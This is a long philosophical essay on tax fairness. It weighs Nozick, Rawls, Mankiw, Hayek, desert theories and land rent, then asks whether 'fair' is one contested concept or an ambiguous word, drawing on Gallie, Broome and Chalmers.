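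Cohen also doubted the fifth premise. Suppose your rolling pin rolls down the hill into a neighbor's kitchen, and he honestly mistakes it for one he lost years ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the rolling pin is still yours. A defender of Nozick can answer that a just transfer requires the owner's knowing agreement as well as the absence of wrongdoing. This explains why the rolling pin is still yours, but it leaves open how much the fans must know about the consequences before their agreement counts.

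Philosophers and political writers still disagree about whether Cohen refuted Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain argument. Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024) says he did. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society* (2026) defends the argument against two prominent criticisms and finds Nozick's position much more defensible than most philosophers now think.

Nagel's broader charge was that Nozick had built his theory on rights he never justified. He called his review "Libertarianism without Foundations," and the blog post *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of* quotes his complaint about an "unargued premise." Nozick had admitted that he lacked a precise theory of where rights come from, but he did offer a reason for them, which Rawls had also used against utilitarianism. A person may accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets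 the benefit. But people have separate lives, so a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. Nozick inferred that we may not sacrifice one person for others. Even if we accept this, a tax sacrifices Ana only if the money was already hers.

### Is income before tax already Ana's?

Nozick thought that taxing wages was on a par with forced labor, because taking what someone earns in some hours is like making them work those hours for somebody else. If Ana earns 120 in 48 weeks, a tax of 20 takes what she earns in eight of them. One difference is that Ana can avoid some of the tax by working less or changing jobs, while a forced laborer can't. Nozick replied that labor would still be forced if the laborer could choose between two tasks, or among three, and so on. Consistent with this view, he described a minimal state that doesn't tax people even to pay for the police.

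In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Nagel and the legal philosopher Liam Murphy rejected the starting point. Reason's *Property Wrongs*, a hostile review, quotes them as denying that people's pretax income and wealth are "theirs in any morally meaningful sense." Ana can earn 120 only in an economy with courts, enforceable contracts and stable money, which a government has to provide and needs taxes to fund. So we can't treat the 120 as what she would have had without the state and then ask how much the state may take. Murphy and Nagel thought people own whatever a fair legal system, including its taxes, leaves them with. To judge whether a system is fair, we have to compare it as a whole with other systems.

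If they are right, the first row of the table must describe a country that has taxes but doesn't redistribute. Their argument removes an objection to redistribution but doesn't give a reason to redistribute. Someone who accepts the argument could still prefer 120 and 40 to the other schemes, perhaps because the total is highest.

Followers of Nozick reply that protecting something isn't the same as creating it. A guard who protects a bank can charge for his work, but he doesn't gain a share of the deposits. We also depend on the police to protect us from assault, and nobody concludes that the state may decide who gets our kidneys. Murphy and Nagel can answer that rights over our bodies are more basic than a right to everything a market would pay us, and that without a legal system people would still have kidneys but wouldn't have pensions or company shares. This answer is more convincing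 for company shares than for the flute that Carla carved.

The disagreement matters to people who would rather leave an egalitarian country than pay its taxes. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, notes that Nagel would not agree that they could take "their" property with them, because he denied that people have property rights independent of society.

### Pay as a measure of contribution

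Market desert requires a link between what people earn and what they contribute, and economic theory seems to supply one. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day, and a fifth, equally skilled baker raises the total to 470. The marginal product of a baker is then 70 loaves. An employer won't pay a baker more than those loaves are worth, and if the employer pays less, a competing bakery can profit by offering a little more. In a perfectly competitive market, pay should therefore settle at the value of the marginal product. If people also deserve the value of what they contribute, they seem to deserve their pay.

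In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (Mankiw, 2010), the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw defends high earners in this way and calls his view the Just Deserts Theory. He begins by arguing that a utilitarian government, which would try to maximize total welfare, would tax height, because tall men earn more on average and can't avoid the tax by becoming shorter. Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that a tall man earning $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more in tax than a short man with the same income. Most people laugh or recoil at this, and Mankiw concludes that their moral intuitions aren't basically utilitarian.

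Rejecting the height tax doesn't show that people believe in desert, since a follower of Nozick would reject it too. Mankiw has better evidence in the public's anger at some rich people and not others. Few people resent Steven Spielberg's or J. K. Rowling's millions, but many resent chief executives who fill the board with friends, or bankers who collect bonuses after a government bailout. He thinks the public is comparing what people get with what they contribute.

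His theory still allows taxation for several purposes. Polluters take more than they contribute, so the government should tax pollution. The people who benefit most from courts and national defense, probably the rich, should pay most for them. Mankiw even defends transfers to the poor, because many well-off people want less poverty but would prefer somebody else to pay for it. The official could therefore tax Ana to help Ben, but Ben has a claim to that help only as long as people like Ana care about him.

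Mankiw attributed this view to Nozick, although Nozick had rejected reward by marginal product as just another pattern. The two views are easy to confuse. *Defending the One Percent* (Mankiw, 2013) opens with a perfectly equal society in which an entrepreneur invents a product and becomes much richer than everyone else. An article from the French research institute OFCE identifies this as Nozick's Chamberlain argument. But for Nozick it is enough that the customers owned their money and agreed to pay. The entrepreneur would be just as entitled to the money if they had paid out of pity.

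Another of Mankiw's arguments is closer to Nozick's. He supposes that any group of people may leave society and trade only among themselves, and will do so if it makes them better off. The economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, as an economy gets larger, the only distributions that give no group a reason to leave are those that a competitive market would produce. But the proof relies on each group taking its own resources with it, so it doesn't establish who should own those resources in the first place.

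### Joint production, bargaining power and luck

If each of the five bakers earns the value of 70 loaves, they get 350 between them, and the other 120 go to whoever owns the ovens. Yet the first four bakers were making an average of 100 loaves each before the fifth arrived. The figure of 70 measures how much the bakery would lose if one baker left, and doesn't identify the loaves that any baker made. Sen argued similarly in the 1980s that economists use marginal products to decide how much of each resource to employ, and that these figures don't show who produced what.

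Workers' marginal products sometimes add up to more than the total they produce together. If an operation worth $10,000 needs both a surgeon and an anesthetist, the hospital loses the whole $10,000 when either is absent, so each has a marginal product of $10,000 and the two add up to $20,000. Defenders of market desert can reply that hospitals employ many surgeons and anesthetists in varying numbers, so hospitals can estimate what one more surgeon or one more anesthetist would add. In standard models where doubling every input doubles the output, marginal products add up to exactly the total. This answers the arithmetical objection, but it doesn't explain why people deserve what they add at the margin.

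Mankiw's argument also depends on competition. *Just Deserts*, an essay published by the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts, criticizes him for relying on marginal productivity and emphasizes bargaining power instead. Suppose a town has one hospital, where a nurse contributes $50 an hour but accepts $35 because she can't easily move. The owners keep the difference. Someone who believes in market desert should want to raise her wage, because she is paid less than she contributes. Under entitlement theory she has no complaint, provided nobody forced or deceived her and the owners acquired the hospital justly.

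The economist Robert Solow, whose response appears in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, complained that Mankiw wrote as if the top 1 percent were mainly innovators. Mankiw can admit that some high pay is undeserved, as he does with the bankers, and still maintain that most of it is deserved. The dispute is therefore partly about facts. But *Just Deserts* says that focusing on people who game the system can distract us from deeper conflicts over who gets what.

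Even in a competitive market, luck is a problem for the claim that people deserve what they earn. Chamberlain was lucky to be tall and to live in a country where people would pay to watch basketball. If a thousand other players had been as good, he would have earned much less for the same performance. Rawls had argued that people don't deserve their talents, and it is even harder to see how Chamberlain could deserve other people's tastes. Nozick replied that we don't have to deserve the things that make us deserving. For example, we give the medal to the fastest runner without asking whether she deserves her strong lungs.

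### Merit with equal chances

The British political theorist David Miller tried to separate luck that undermines desert from luck that doesn't. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he argued that a poor archer doesn't deserve the prize if a gust of wind carries his arrow into the bullseye, but an archer who shoots well does, even if she was lucky to get the chance to compete. By this test, Chamberlain can deserve to be paid for playing well, but an investor whose worthless shares soar because of an unforeseen war doesn't deserve the gain.

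Miller thought prices were a reasonable measure of contribution, because they show what other people will give up for a service. But he didn't think this justified incomes as unequal as those in actual markets, and he applied desert only to people who work together for their own purposes, as in a business. He also thought that members of a community should meet one another's needs and that citizens should have equal rights. A follower of Miller could therefore say that Ana deserves more than Ben and still support taxing her to pay for his kidney treatment.

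Thomas Mulligan, an American philosopher, gives merit a larger role. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), he argues that justice consists in giving people what they deserve on their merits, against a background of equal opportunity. On his view, if a shop owner hires his nephew instead of a better applicant, the applicant has suffered an injustice. Under entitlement theory, the owner may hire whomever he likes. Many admirers of the market would dislike some of what Mulligan's theory requires. Rich parents can buy their children a head start, so equal opportunity requires action on inherited wealth and on the schools of poor children. Mulligan favors high taxes on inheritances and also wants to tax economic rent, which is income above what is needed to get someone to supply their work or property.

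### Rent on inherited land

Suppose Ana still has 120 with no tax, but 90 of it is rent from farmland she inherited and only 30 comes from her work, while Ben earns 40 from his. If her grandfather bought the land honestly from someone who was entitled to it, all 120 is hers under Nozick's theory. Nozick complained that people who ask whether heirs should receive property forget to ask whether owners may give it away.

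Someone who believes in market desert can't defend the 90 this way. The land adds to the harvest, but Ana didn't make the land, and it would grow the same wheat if somebody else owned it. If incomes matched what each person contributed by working, Ana would have 30 and Ben 40.

Mankiw doesn't address this difference. He argues that because every factor of production, such as labor or land, earns the value of its marginal product, each person's income reflects what that person contributed. This follows only if the owner of a field gets credit for what the field produces. If Ana chooses good tenants and maintains the drains, she does contribute, but through work, and her 30 can include payment for it. If her grandfather gave up other things to buy the land, he might have deserved it and had every right to leave it to her. That would explain why she is entitled to the land, but she still wouldn't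 deserve it.

In the original example, taxing Ana lowers the total because she works less. The amount of land doesn't shrink when its owner pays more tax, so the official could take part of the 90 without reducing output. This is one reason the nineteenth-century American writer Henry George wanted to fund government from a tax on land values. Under market desert, Ana has no grounds to object to the official taking this money, but Ben has no claim to it either, because neither of them made the land.

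Left-libertarians do think Ben has a claim. They agree with Nozick that people own themselves and may keep what they earn by working, but they believe everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. If the official split the rent equally, Ana would have 75 and Ben 85. Changing only the principle of acquisition in Nozick's theory can therefore lead to substantial redistribution.

### Hayek's market without merit

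The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it was a mistake to defend markets by claiming that they reward merit. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he distinguished the merit of what people do from its value to others. If ten chemists work equally hard and intelligently on the same disease and one happens to find the cure, their merit is the same, but only one of them has something that patients will pay for. To reward merit, we would have to know how hard each chemist tried and with what motives, and Hayek thought nobody could know this about other people. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* quotes him as objecting to any "deliberately chosen pattern of distribution," whether equal or unequal.

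Hayek defended market prices because they guide what people do next. If the price of tin rises, manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Wages also direct people toward work that others want. A coal miner may lose his livelihood because customers switch to another fuel, even though he is as skilled and diligent as ever. Hayek admitted that such losses are often undeserved. He later argued that it makes no sense to call the overall result just or unjust, since nobody designed it. He still accepted a guaranteed minimum income for people who couldn't support themselves in the market.

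Nozick noticed that Hayek, after rejecting patterns of distribution, introduced one himself by suggesting that people in a free society get paid according to how much they benefit others. More exactly, they get paid for benefiting people who have money. A doctor with poor patients will usually earn less than one with rich patients, even if she does more good. Market incomes therefore depend on how much money other people already had, and anyone who thinks people deserve their market incomes has to explain why that earlier distribution was fair too.

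Hayek's claim that nobody is responsible for the overall result is also questionable. A government that could build a flood barrier and doesn't has made a decision, even though nobody intends the flood. Likewise, the official didn't set the prices of Ana's and Ben's work, but he knows what will happen if he chooses no tax.

### Desert as an argument for redistribution

Some desert theorists think people deserve reward in proportion to their effort, not the value of what they contribute. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski defended this view, called effort desert, in the 1980s. Ana and Ben work equal hours. If they also work equally hard, Ana doesn't deserve three times as much, however much buyers prefer her work. Equal incomes of 60 would match their efforts exactly, but under the high tax Ana has only about 8 percent more than Ben, and both are better off than they would be with equal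 incomes. Someone who cares about both effort and how well people live could reasonably choose the high tax.

Training counts as effort too. Suppose Ana spent 6 years on unpaid training and then worked for 34, while Ben worked for 40. Ana would need about 18 percent more than Ben in each year of work to get the same lifetime reward. With no tax, she gets 200 percent more.

The usual objection to rewarding effort is that effort can be useless. A man who digs a ditch with a spoon works harder than one who uses a shovel, but few people would pay him more. Defenders can reply that only sensible effort counts, but they still have to measure it and answer Rawls's point that even the willingness to try depends partly on upbringing.

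People who don't think effort makes income deserved can still find some profits undeserved. Suppose a company buys its only competitor and raises the price of a drug from $10 to $30 without improving it. Its shareholders get richer, while some patients stop taking the drug. Critics call such monopoly profits unearned. A believer in market desert should agree, because the owners are collecting more while contributing less, and could support breaking up the company or taxing the extra profit. A follower of Nozick would see no injustice as long as the companies' owners acquired their property justly and agreed to the sale.

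Some monopolies, such as copyright, are harder to judge. Rowling earns as much as she does partly because copyright stops other publishers from selling her books. In many countries it lasts for 70 years after the author's death. If it ended five years after publication, she would have earned much less for the same books. Anyone who uses her income to measure her contribution first has to decide how long copyright should last.

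## Is fairness one concept with rival interpretations, or one word with several meanings?

Rawls, Nozick and Mankiw would each give the official different advice about Ana and Ben, and each would call his own advice fair or just. They may share one general concept and disagree about what it requires. They may share a special kind of concept, one that people can never stop disputing. Or they may have no concept in common, so that "fair" has several meanings, just as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. The answer matters because two people who use a word in different senses don't contradict each other.

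### Sharing a concept

Rawls noticed that people who disagree about justice still agree that a society needs principles for assigning rights and duties and for dividing what its members produce together, and that each is ready to propose some. He identified the concept of justice with the role that all their proposals play. According to *Justice, concept of* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, he had already suggested the distinction between concept and conceptions in his early papers. He credited it to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

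People with different conceptions of justice can all accept Rawls's formula, because each decides which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance between claims is proper. Mankiw can say that the high tax fails to balance Ana's income against her contribution, while Rawls can say that with no tax, her talent, an arbitrary fact, determines how Ben lives. Rawls himself wrote that the distinction between the shared concept and these conceptions "settles no important questions."

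Nozick doesn't fit so easily, because he complained that even the term "distributive justice" wasn't neutral, since it suggests that somebody is handing out shares. To include him, we have to describe the role more loosely, perhaps as deciding who may rightly hold what. The concept becomes less informative each time we loosen the description to admit another theory.

In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin imagined a community whose members all think courtesy means showing respect but disagree about what respect requires. Respect is the concept, and their accounts of what it requires are conceptions of it. He wasn't sure anyone could state the concept of justice as usefully as this, but he thought disputes about justice would still make sense if nobody could. He also thought one conception could be better than the rest, so people who argue over conceptions are looking for a right answer.

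Knight quotes Dworkin as saying that a defense of one conception of equality or liberty "must draw on values beyond itself." A citizen who wants no tax would therefore have to show that his view of fairness fits an attractive view of freedom or responsibility, and his opponents would have to do the same for theirs. Each side may succeed by its own standards. An article on the libertarian site Mises Wire accepts Dworkin's starting point, that everyone is owed equal concern, but argues that we show equal concern by taking people as we find them. It says that correcting for their different talents and resources would drastically interfere with their freedom. Dworkin's method thus gives the citizens a way to argue about fairness but doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

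### Treating equals equally

The oldest attempt to state what users of the word share comes from Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that everyone thinks a just distribution follows merit of some sort, but that people disagree about the sort. Democrats counted being a free man as merit, so all free men should have equal shares. Supporters of oligarchy counted wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy counted excellence. Aristotle expressed the part they agreed on as a proportion:

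Ana's share ÷ Ben's share = Ana's merit ÷ Ben's merit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) treats proportional equality as a more precise version of the simpler rule that we should treat people equally if they are equal in the relevant respect. Two people receive equal shares in the special case where they have equal merit.

Ana has 3 times Ben's income with no tax, about 1.8 times under the moderate tax, 1.08 times under the high tax and the same income under the last scheme. Aristotle's rule of proportional equality favors no tax if merit is the market value of their work, which is three to one, and equal incomes if merit is hours worked or simply being a citizen. Someone who found a respect in which Ana exceeds Ben by 20 to 11 could use the same rule to defend the moderate tax. According to the encyclopedia, egalitarians and their opponents both accept proportional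 equality, but it remains empty until someone specifies which features count.

However, not all four citizens accept even the proportion. The citizen who follows the difference principle chooses 70 and 65 for Ben's sake, not because he thinks Ana's and Ben's merits are in that ratio. Nozick rejected the proportion along with every other pattern. Desert, whether based on contribution or effort, is the theory that fits the proportion best.

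All four accept the simpler rule, but it excludes little more than favoritism. Another Mises Wire article interprets the rule as giving everyone the same rights. A supporter of the high tax could reply that everyone has the same rights if one tax schedule applies to all.

### Claims in proportion to their strength

In 1990, the British philosopher and economist John Broome proposed a more specific rule: fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. By a claim, he meant a particular kind of reason for giving somebody something. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, explains it by contrast with two other kinds:

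- A parent wins a laptop and gives it to the daughter, who will use it to design games that her brother can enjoy too. This does the most good, but the parent didn't owe her the laptop.
- Several people are lost in a desert with one bottle of water, which one of them bought the day before. The buyer has a right that settles who may decide about the water. Philosophers call this a side constraint.
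- Two survivors of a shipwreck, aged 7 and 18, have one life preserver. The child needs it more. Need gives the child a claim, which is a duty owed to that person but doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the other survivor has a claim too.

Broome's rule explains why lotteries can be fair. Suppose two patients of the same age need the only available kidney, and one of them would live three days longer with it than the other. Giving her the kidney outright would ignore the other patient's claim, which is almost as strong. Doctors can't divide the kidney, but a lottery would give each patient a chance of getting it.

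The rule also separates what is fair from what is best, so the fairest scheme in the table may not be the best one. When claims are equal, the rule reduces to a principle that *Treating Broome Fairly* states as "Treat equal claims equally." Broome accepted that giving nobody anything satisfies this principle perfectly. So if Ana and Ben have equal claims to income, zero each is just as fair as 60 each. The official prefers 60 each because he also wants to satisfy people's claims as far as possible. For the same reason, he might choose the high tax, which is slightly less fair but leaves both better off.

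Broome didn't settle which reasons are claims. Wu also sets that question aside, and argues that Broome's rule is compatible with a theory on which fairness depends on what people deserve compared with one another. If contribution is the only source of claims, Ana's claim is three times as strong as Ben's and the rule favors no tax. If both have equal claims as members of the same society, it favors equal incomes. Entitlement theory is harder to fit to the rule, because Ana's ownership looks like a side constraint, as with the bottle of water, and if it is one, there are no claims to compare. Wu therefore presents entitlement theory as a competitor to Broome's theory, not a version of it.

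In *Fairness*, Hooker (2005) contrasts Broome's theory with two popular views. On the first, fairness is the equal and impartial application of rules, so any of the four schemes is fair if the official applies it consistently. On the second, fairness is whatever is morally right all things considered, so the fair scheme can't be the wrong one. If these two views and Broome's are all conceptions of one concept, that concept can't contain much more than the idea that fairness is a good way of treating people.

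### Gallie's seven conditions

Perhaps it was a mistake to look for agreed content. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that using some concepts properly inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper use. He imagined teams that play a game like skittles, each in its own style. One relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. There are no points or referees. Supporters of each team call it "the champions" because they think it plays best, and they try to win over everyone else. At any moment one team has the most supporters, but supporters of the other teams don't accept that it is the best.

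Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind. Fairness clearly meets the first four.

| Gallie's condition | Fairness |
|---|---|
| 1. The concept expresses approval of some achievement. | Yes: people praise a tax when they call it fair. |
| 2. The achievement has several parts. | Yes: they include meeting needs, rewarding work and keeping agreements. |
| 3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently. | Yes: Sen's three children each appeal to a different one. |
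| 4. New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict. | Yes: people now argue about fair shares of carbon emissions. |
| 5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria. | Sometimes |
| 6. All sides derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept. | Doubtful |
| 7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. | Plausible in philosophy, less so in election campaigns |

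Gallie used social justice as one of his examples and thought it had only two descriptions. In the one he called liberal, people of merit receive what they are due. In the one he called socialist, people cooperate to produce the necessities of a decent life and distribute them to everyone who takes part. He thought any serious morality contained both, and pointed out that we sometimes encourage children to show what they can do and sometimes to pitch in for the family. These two descriptions fit the dispute between Mankiw and Rawls well, but Nozick has no obvious place in them because he appealed to neither merit nor cooperation.

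The fifth condition fails when the four citizens first write to the official, because none of them knows that the others mean something different. It could hold once they compared letters. A good example of the seventh condition comes from the history of egalitarianism, where Cohen credited Dworkin with taking the strongest idea of the anti-egalitarian right, that people are responsible for their choices, and making it part of a theory of equality. Gallie admitted that competition could also do more harm than good, for instance by dividing people into hostile camps.

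The sixth condition matters most to Gallie's argument. He expected critics to say that the skittles teams are simply confused, since one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and that they should stop arguing over a title and admit that they have different aims. He thought this challenge was reasonable and that the first five conditions couldn't meet it. He answered that the teams compete for the same title only if they all developed their styles by imitating a common exemplar, such as an earlier team that everyone agrees played the game as it should be played.

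Such an exemplar is hard to find for fairness. For democracy, Gallie could point to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution. But socialists and followers of Nozick look back to different heroes. The best candidates are everyday cases, since nobody thinks it is fair for a referee to take bribes or for a child to take two turns. However, people would agree about these cases even if "fair" had several meanings, as long as each one condemned both acts.

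### Critics and defenders of Gallie

Other philosophers objected to the exemplar on principle. Ernest Gellner thought that Gallie had undermined his own idea by hiding an uncontested concept behind every contested one. Michael Freeden, a British theorist of ideologies, objected that an authoritative original implies a correct use from which later users have strayed. A looser exemplar, made up of many traditions and cases, avoids this objection but makes it less clear that everyone is arguing about the same thing.

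A different criticism is that Gallie confused endless dispute with the absence of an answer. One conception of fairness might be correct even if people never agree on it, just as the earth moved during the centuries when people argued about whether it did. In 1985, the philosopher Christine Swanton argued that a concept can be disputed in the way Gallie described and still have a best conception. Gallie could retreat to the claim that we have no general method for deciding between conceptions. That is easier to believe, but it would mean the dispute is endless because of the limits of our methods, which might improve.

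Another objection, which Pennanen attributes to John Gray and Ruth Zimmerling in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, is that it makes no sense for someone who accepts the theory to join a dispute that nobody can win. Gallie's partial answer was that an argument can have force without persuading everyone, and can give someone who is already wavering a good reason to change sides. Suppose a citizen opposes any tax because he thinks Ana has earned her 120, and then learns that 90 of it is rent from inherited land. He now has a good reason to change his mind. A follower of Nozick has no such reason, but can understand why the other citizen changed his mind.

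Recent defenders have kept the idea of essentially contested concepts but given up parts of Gallie's theory. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, divides Gallie's seven conditions into four about a concept's meaning and three about how people use it, and drops the last two, including the exemplar. On this version, people dispute such concepts because the concepts refer to ideals or to things we can fully understand only in light of ideals. The parties can each sincerely believe their own view is best, as opposing lawyers in a trial may. Van der Burg adds that people sometimes disagree about whether a concept involves an ideal at all, and fairness may be an example. Someone who thinks being fair just means applying the same rules to everyone can check whether an official is fair without consulting any ideal of society.

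In the dissertation *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Pennanen (2021) concludes that attempts to show that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Pennanen instead identifies essentially contested concepts by their function, which is to persuade others within a reasonable disagreement, rather than by a special internal structure. In the article on dual character, Pennanen compares them with concepts that have both descriptive and normative criteria. We might say that a person who runs experiments all day but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense but not a true scientist in another. Likewise, a citizen might grant that a tax follows the rules but deny that it is truly fair, which helps to explain how people can accept the same facts about a tax and still disagree about its fairness. But they might have different values in mind when they say "truly," and Pennanen doesn't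 claim to have solved that problem.

### Is "fair" like "bank"?

The word "fair" certainly has several meanings, since people also speak of fair hair and fair weather. It is less clear whether Rawls and Nozick use it in different senses when they talk about incomes. Linguists and philosophers have developed several tests for ambiguity, which we can apply to the four citizens:

- **Opposites.** The opposite of fair hair is dark hair, and the opposite of fair weather is foul weather. All four citizens call the schemes they reject "unfair."
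- **Joint use.** "The angler and the accountant both spent the day at the bank" is a pun if one was by a river and the other in an office. "Each citizen voted for the scheme he thought fair" is not a pun, although the citizens used four different standards.
- **Denial.** "The bank where he fishes isn't a bank" can be true, because the word can change its meaning halfway through. "The fair scheme isn't fair" sounds like a contradiction.
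- **Translation.** French has different words for the two kinds of bank, *rive* and *banque*. But French supporters and opponents of a tax can argue about whether it is *juste*, just as English speakers argue about whether it is fair.

All four results suggest that "fair" isn't ambiguous in the way that "bank" is. They are weaker evidence against a subtler ambiguity, because closely related meanings often pass the same tests. In "The book weighs a kilo and has a sad ending," the book is first an object and then a story, yet the sentence sounds natural. Aristotle thought that "justice" was ambiguous in this way. He contrasted it with the Greek word *kleis*, whose two meanings, "collarbone" and "key", are so far apart that everyone notices the ambiguity. The meanings of "justice" are close enough to escape notice. He also warned that when a word is ambiguous, its opposite usually is too, so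 it proves little that all four citizens say "unfair".

Aristotle distinguished two meanings of justice, obeying the law and taking no more than one's share. A soldier who throws away his shield in fear breaks the law but isn't greedy, so he is unjust only in the first sense. By contrast, Aristotle said democrats and oligarchs agreed that distribution should follow merit but disagreed about what merit was, as people do when they share a concept but have different conceptions of it.

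Fairness may be a similar mixture. When one person says that a vote was fair and another says that the resulting tax isn't, they may be using related senses of the word, one for procedures and one for shares. If so, they can both be right. Distinguishing these senses doesn't resolve the disagreement between Rawls and Mankiw, because both are talking about shares.

The tests also can't rule out that "fair" has one meaning but a changing standard, as "tall" does. A tall child may be shorter than a short adult, yet "tall" isn't ambiguous. Hart made this comparison because he thought justice combined a constant rule, to treat like cases alike, with a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike. If the criterion depends on the speaker, two people could call different taxes fair without contradicting each other, even though the word has only one meaning.

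### How ideologies fix a meaning

Freeden's work on ideologies suggests why all four citizens thought their letters were clear, even though "fair" leaves so much open. He argued that political concepts have more possible parts than anyone can combine, and that some are incompatible. People who want to act together have to choose among them, because a government has to adopt one policy or another. An ideology selects some of the parts and treats the result as what the word means, a process Freeden called decontestation.

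In his account, an ideology fixes the meaning of one concept by linking it to others. A libertarian connects fairness with property, contracts and freedom from coercion, so a fair tax leaves Ana with what buyers chose to pay her. A socialist connects it with need and solidarity, so a fair tax brings Ben closer to Ana. People who have spent years among others with the same associations may not notice that they have chosen an interpretation. They are likely to think an opponent who calls a different tax fair is misusing the word.

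A 2011 paper on fairness from the British think tank Policy Exchange is partly an example. It presents its own concept of fairness as one that policymakers already apply. It also describes contracts, family obligations and private property as the foundations of human society. Nozick would say that holdings based on property and contracts are fair. Policy Exchange instead accepts that these institutions create unfairness, but concludes that governments should be reluctant to correct it, which Nozick's followers would welcome. Policy Exchange does show some awareness that people can define words as they like, since a footnote quotes Humpty Dumpty's boast that a word means just what he chooses it to mean.

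Freeden explains why people feel certain about what fairness means, but he doesn't settle whether any of them is right or whether fairness is a single concept. A group could fix the meaning of "fair" by interpreting a concept it shares with its opponents, or by adopting one meaning of an ambiguous word.

### Do the four citizens contradict one another?

One citizen says that no tax is the fair scheme, and another says that the high tax is. If they share a concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it, they contradict each other. At most one is right, and both are wrong if the fair scheme is the moderate tax. Dworkin would tell them to keep arguing, because one conception may really be the best.

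If fairness is essentially contested, people who call different schemes fair contradict each other, because they are applying the same concept. But each can be reasonable, and Gallie would not expect any general principle to show who is mistaken.

If "fair" is ambiguous, both speakers can be telling the truth, like a customer who says that the bank is closed and an angler who says that the bank is muddy. They may still want the official to do different things, or argue from premises that can't be weighed against each other, as Alasdair MacIntyre thought happened in many moral disputes. But neither needs to deny what the other said. The official could choose the high tax and truthfully say that he had picked the fair scheme, and his successor could abolish the tax and truthfully say the same. On the other two accounts, at least one of those statements is false.

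## Would the disagreement remain if nobody used the word?

Suppose the official returns the four letters and asks the citizens to write again without using "fair" or a synonym such as "just." If they disagreed only because they used the word in different senses, they should now find that they agree about what he should do. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends this procedure for philosophical arguments in general.

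### Barring the word

A verbal dispute arises only because the parties use a word differently, and it ends once they see this. In William James's famous example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James's friends couldn't agree on whether the man goes around the squirrel. He does if "going around" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, beside it and behind it, because the squirrel keeps its belly toward him. The friends agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved, so they had nothing left to argue about once they distinguished the two meanings.

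People can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy, so their dispute isn't merely verbal. To test whether a dispute is merely verbal, Chalmers bars the disputed word and looks for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original argument. If he finds one, the dispute wasn't merely verbal. In a variant of the test, each side gets its own numbered version of the word. Suppose a lottery gives a nurse the Christmas shift for the third year running. One colleague calls this fair because everyone had the same chance (fairness-1), and another calls it unfair because the same person always bears the burden (fairness-2). Each can accept what the other says. If both think the result should stand, they have nothing left to dispute, but if one of them wants a new draw, they still disagree about what to do.

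The same test works on the citizen who wants equal incomes and the one who accepts Nozick's entitlement theory. For them, let fairness-1 mean that Ana and Ben have the same income, and let fairness-2 mean that both have only what they acquired without violating anyone's rights. Suppose that Ana and her buyers all got their money honestly.

| Question | Egalitarian | Entitlement theorist |
|---|---|---|
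| Do equal incomes satisfy fairness-1? | Yes | Yes |
| Does no tax satisfy fairness-1? | No | No |
| Do equal incomes satisfy fairness-2? | No | No |
| Does no tax satisfy fairness-2? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the official take money from Ana to help Ben? | Yes | No |

They agree about both kinds of fairness and still disagree about what the official should do. So their dispute isn't merely verbal, even if they have been using "fair" in two senses.

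A skeptic could say "should" is ambiguous too, and give each side its own numbered version. The egalitarian would then say the official should-1 tax Ana, the entitlement theorist would say he should-2 leave her alone, and each could accept the other's sentence. But the official can't do both, so he would ask which "should" to follow, and they would disagree again. Chalmers thinks some concepts, which he calls bedrock concepts, are so basic that we can't restate disputes about them in simpler terms. The moral "ought" is a plausible candidate. Barring words can therefore go too far. If the citizens also gave up "should," "right" and "reason," they might have no way to state their disagreement, but they would still vote for different schemes.

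Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over, which the official can't do here.

### Arguing over how to use a word

Chalmers accepts that what a term ought to cover can be a serious practical question. The American philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell developed this idea in 2013. One of their examples is torture, which the United Nations defines broadly enough to include deliberately causing severe suffering to get information. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Two people who follow these definitions can describe an interrogation in the same way, yet one calls it torture and the other denies it. Each uses the word correctly by their own definition,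 but they still disagree about which acts should be called torture, and this matters because we forbid torture and punish torturers. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of argument metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word to press for a particular way of using it.

"Fair" is a good candidate for such a negotiation because people generally think they should do what is fair. If a constitution required taxes to be fair, whoever settled the word's meaning would settle much of tax policy. Ana and Ben's official is in the same position, since his only instruction is to choose the fair scheme.

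If Plunkett and Sundell are right, one citizen can say "the high tax is fair" and another can disagree by saying "no, it isn't," even when each sentence is true in its speaker's sense of "fair." The apparent disagreement among the four citizens is therefore weaker evidence that they share a concept.

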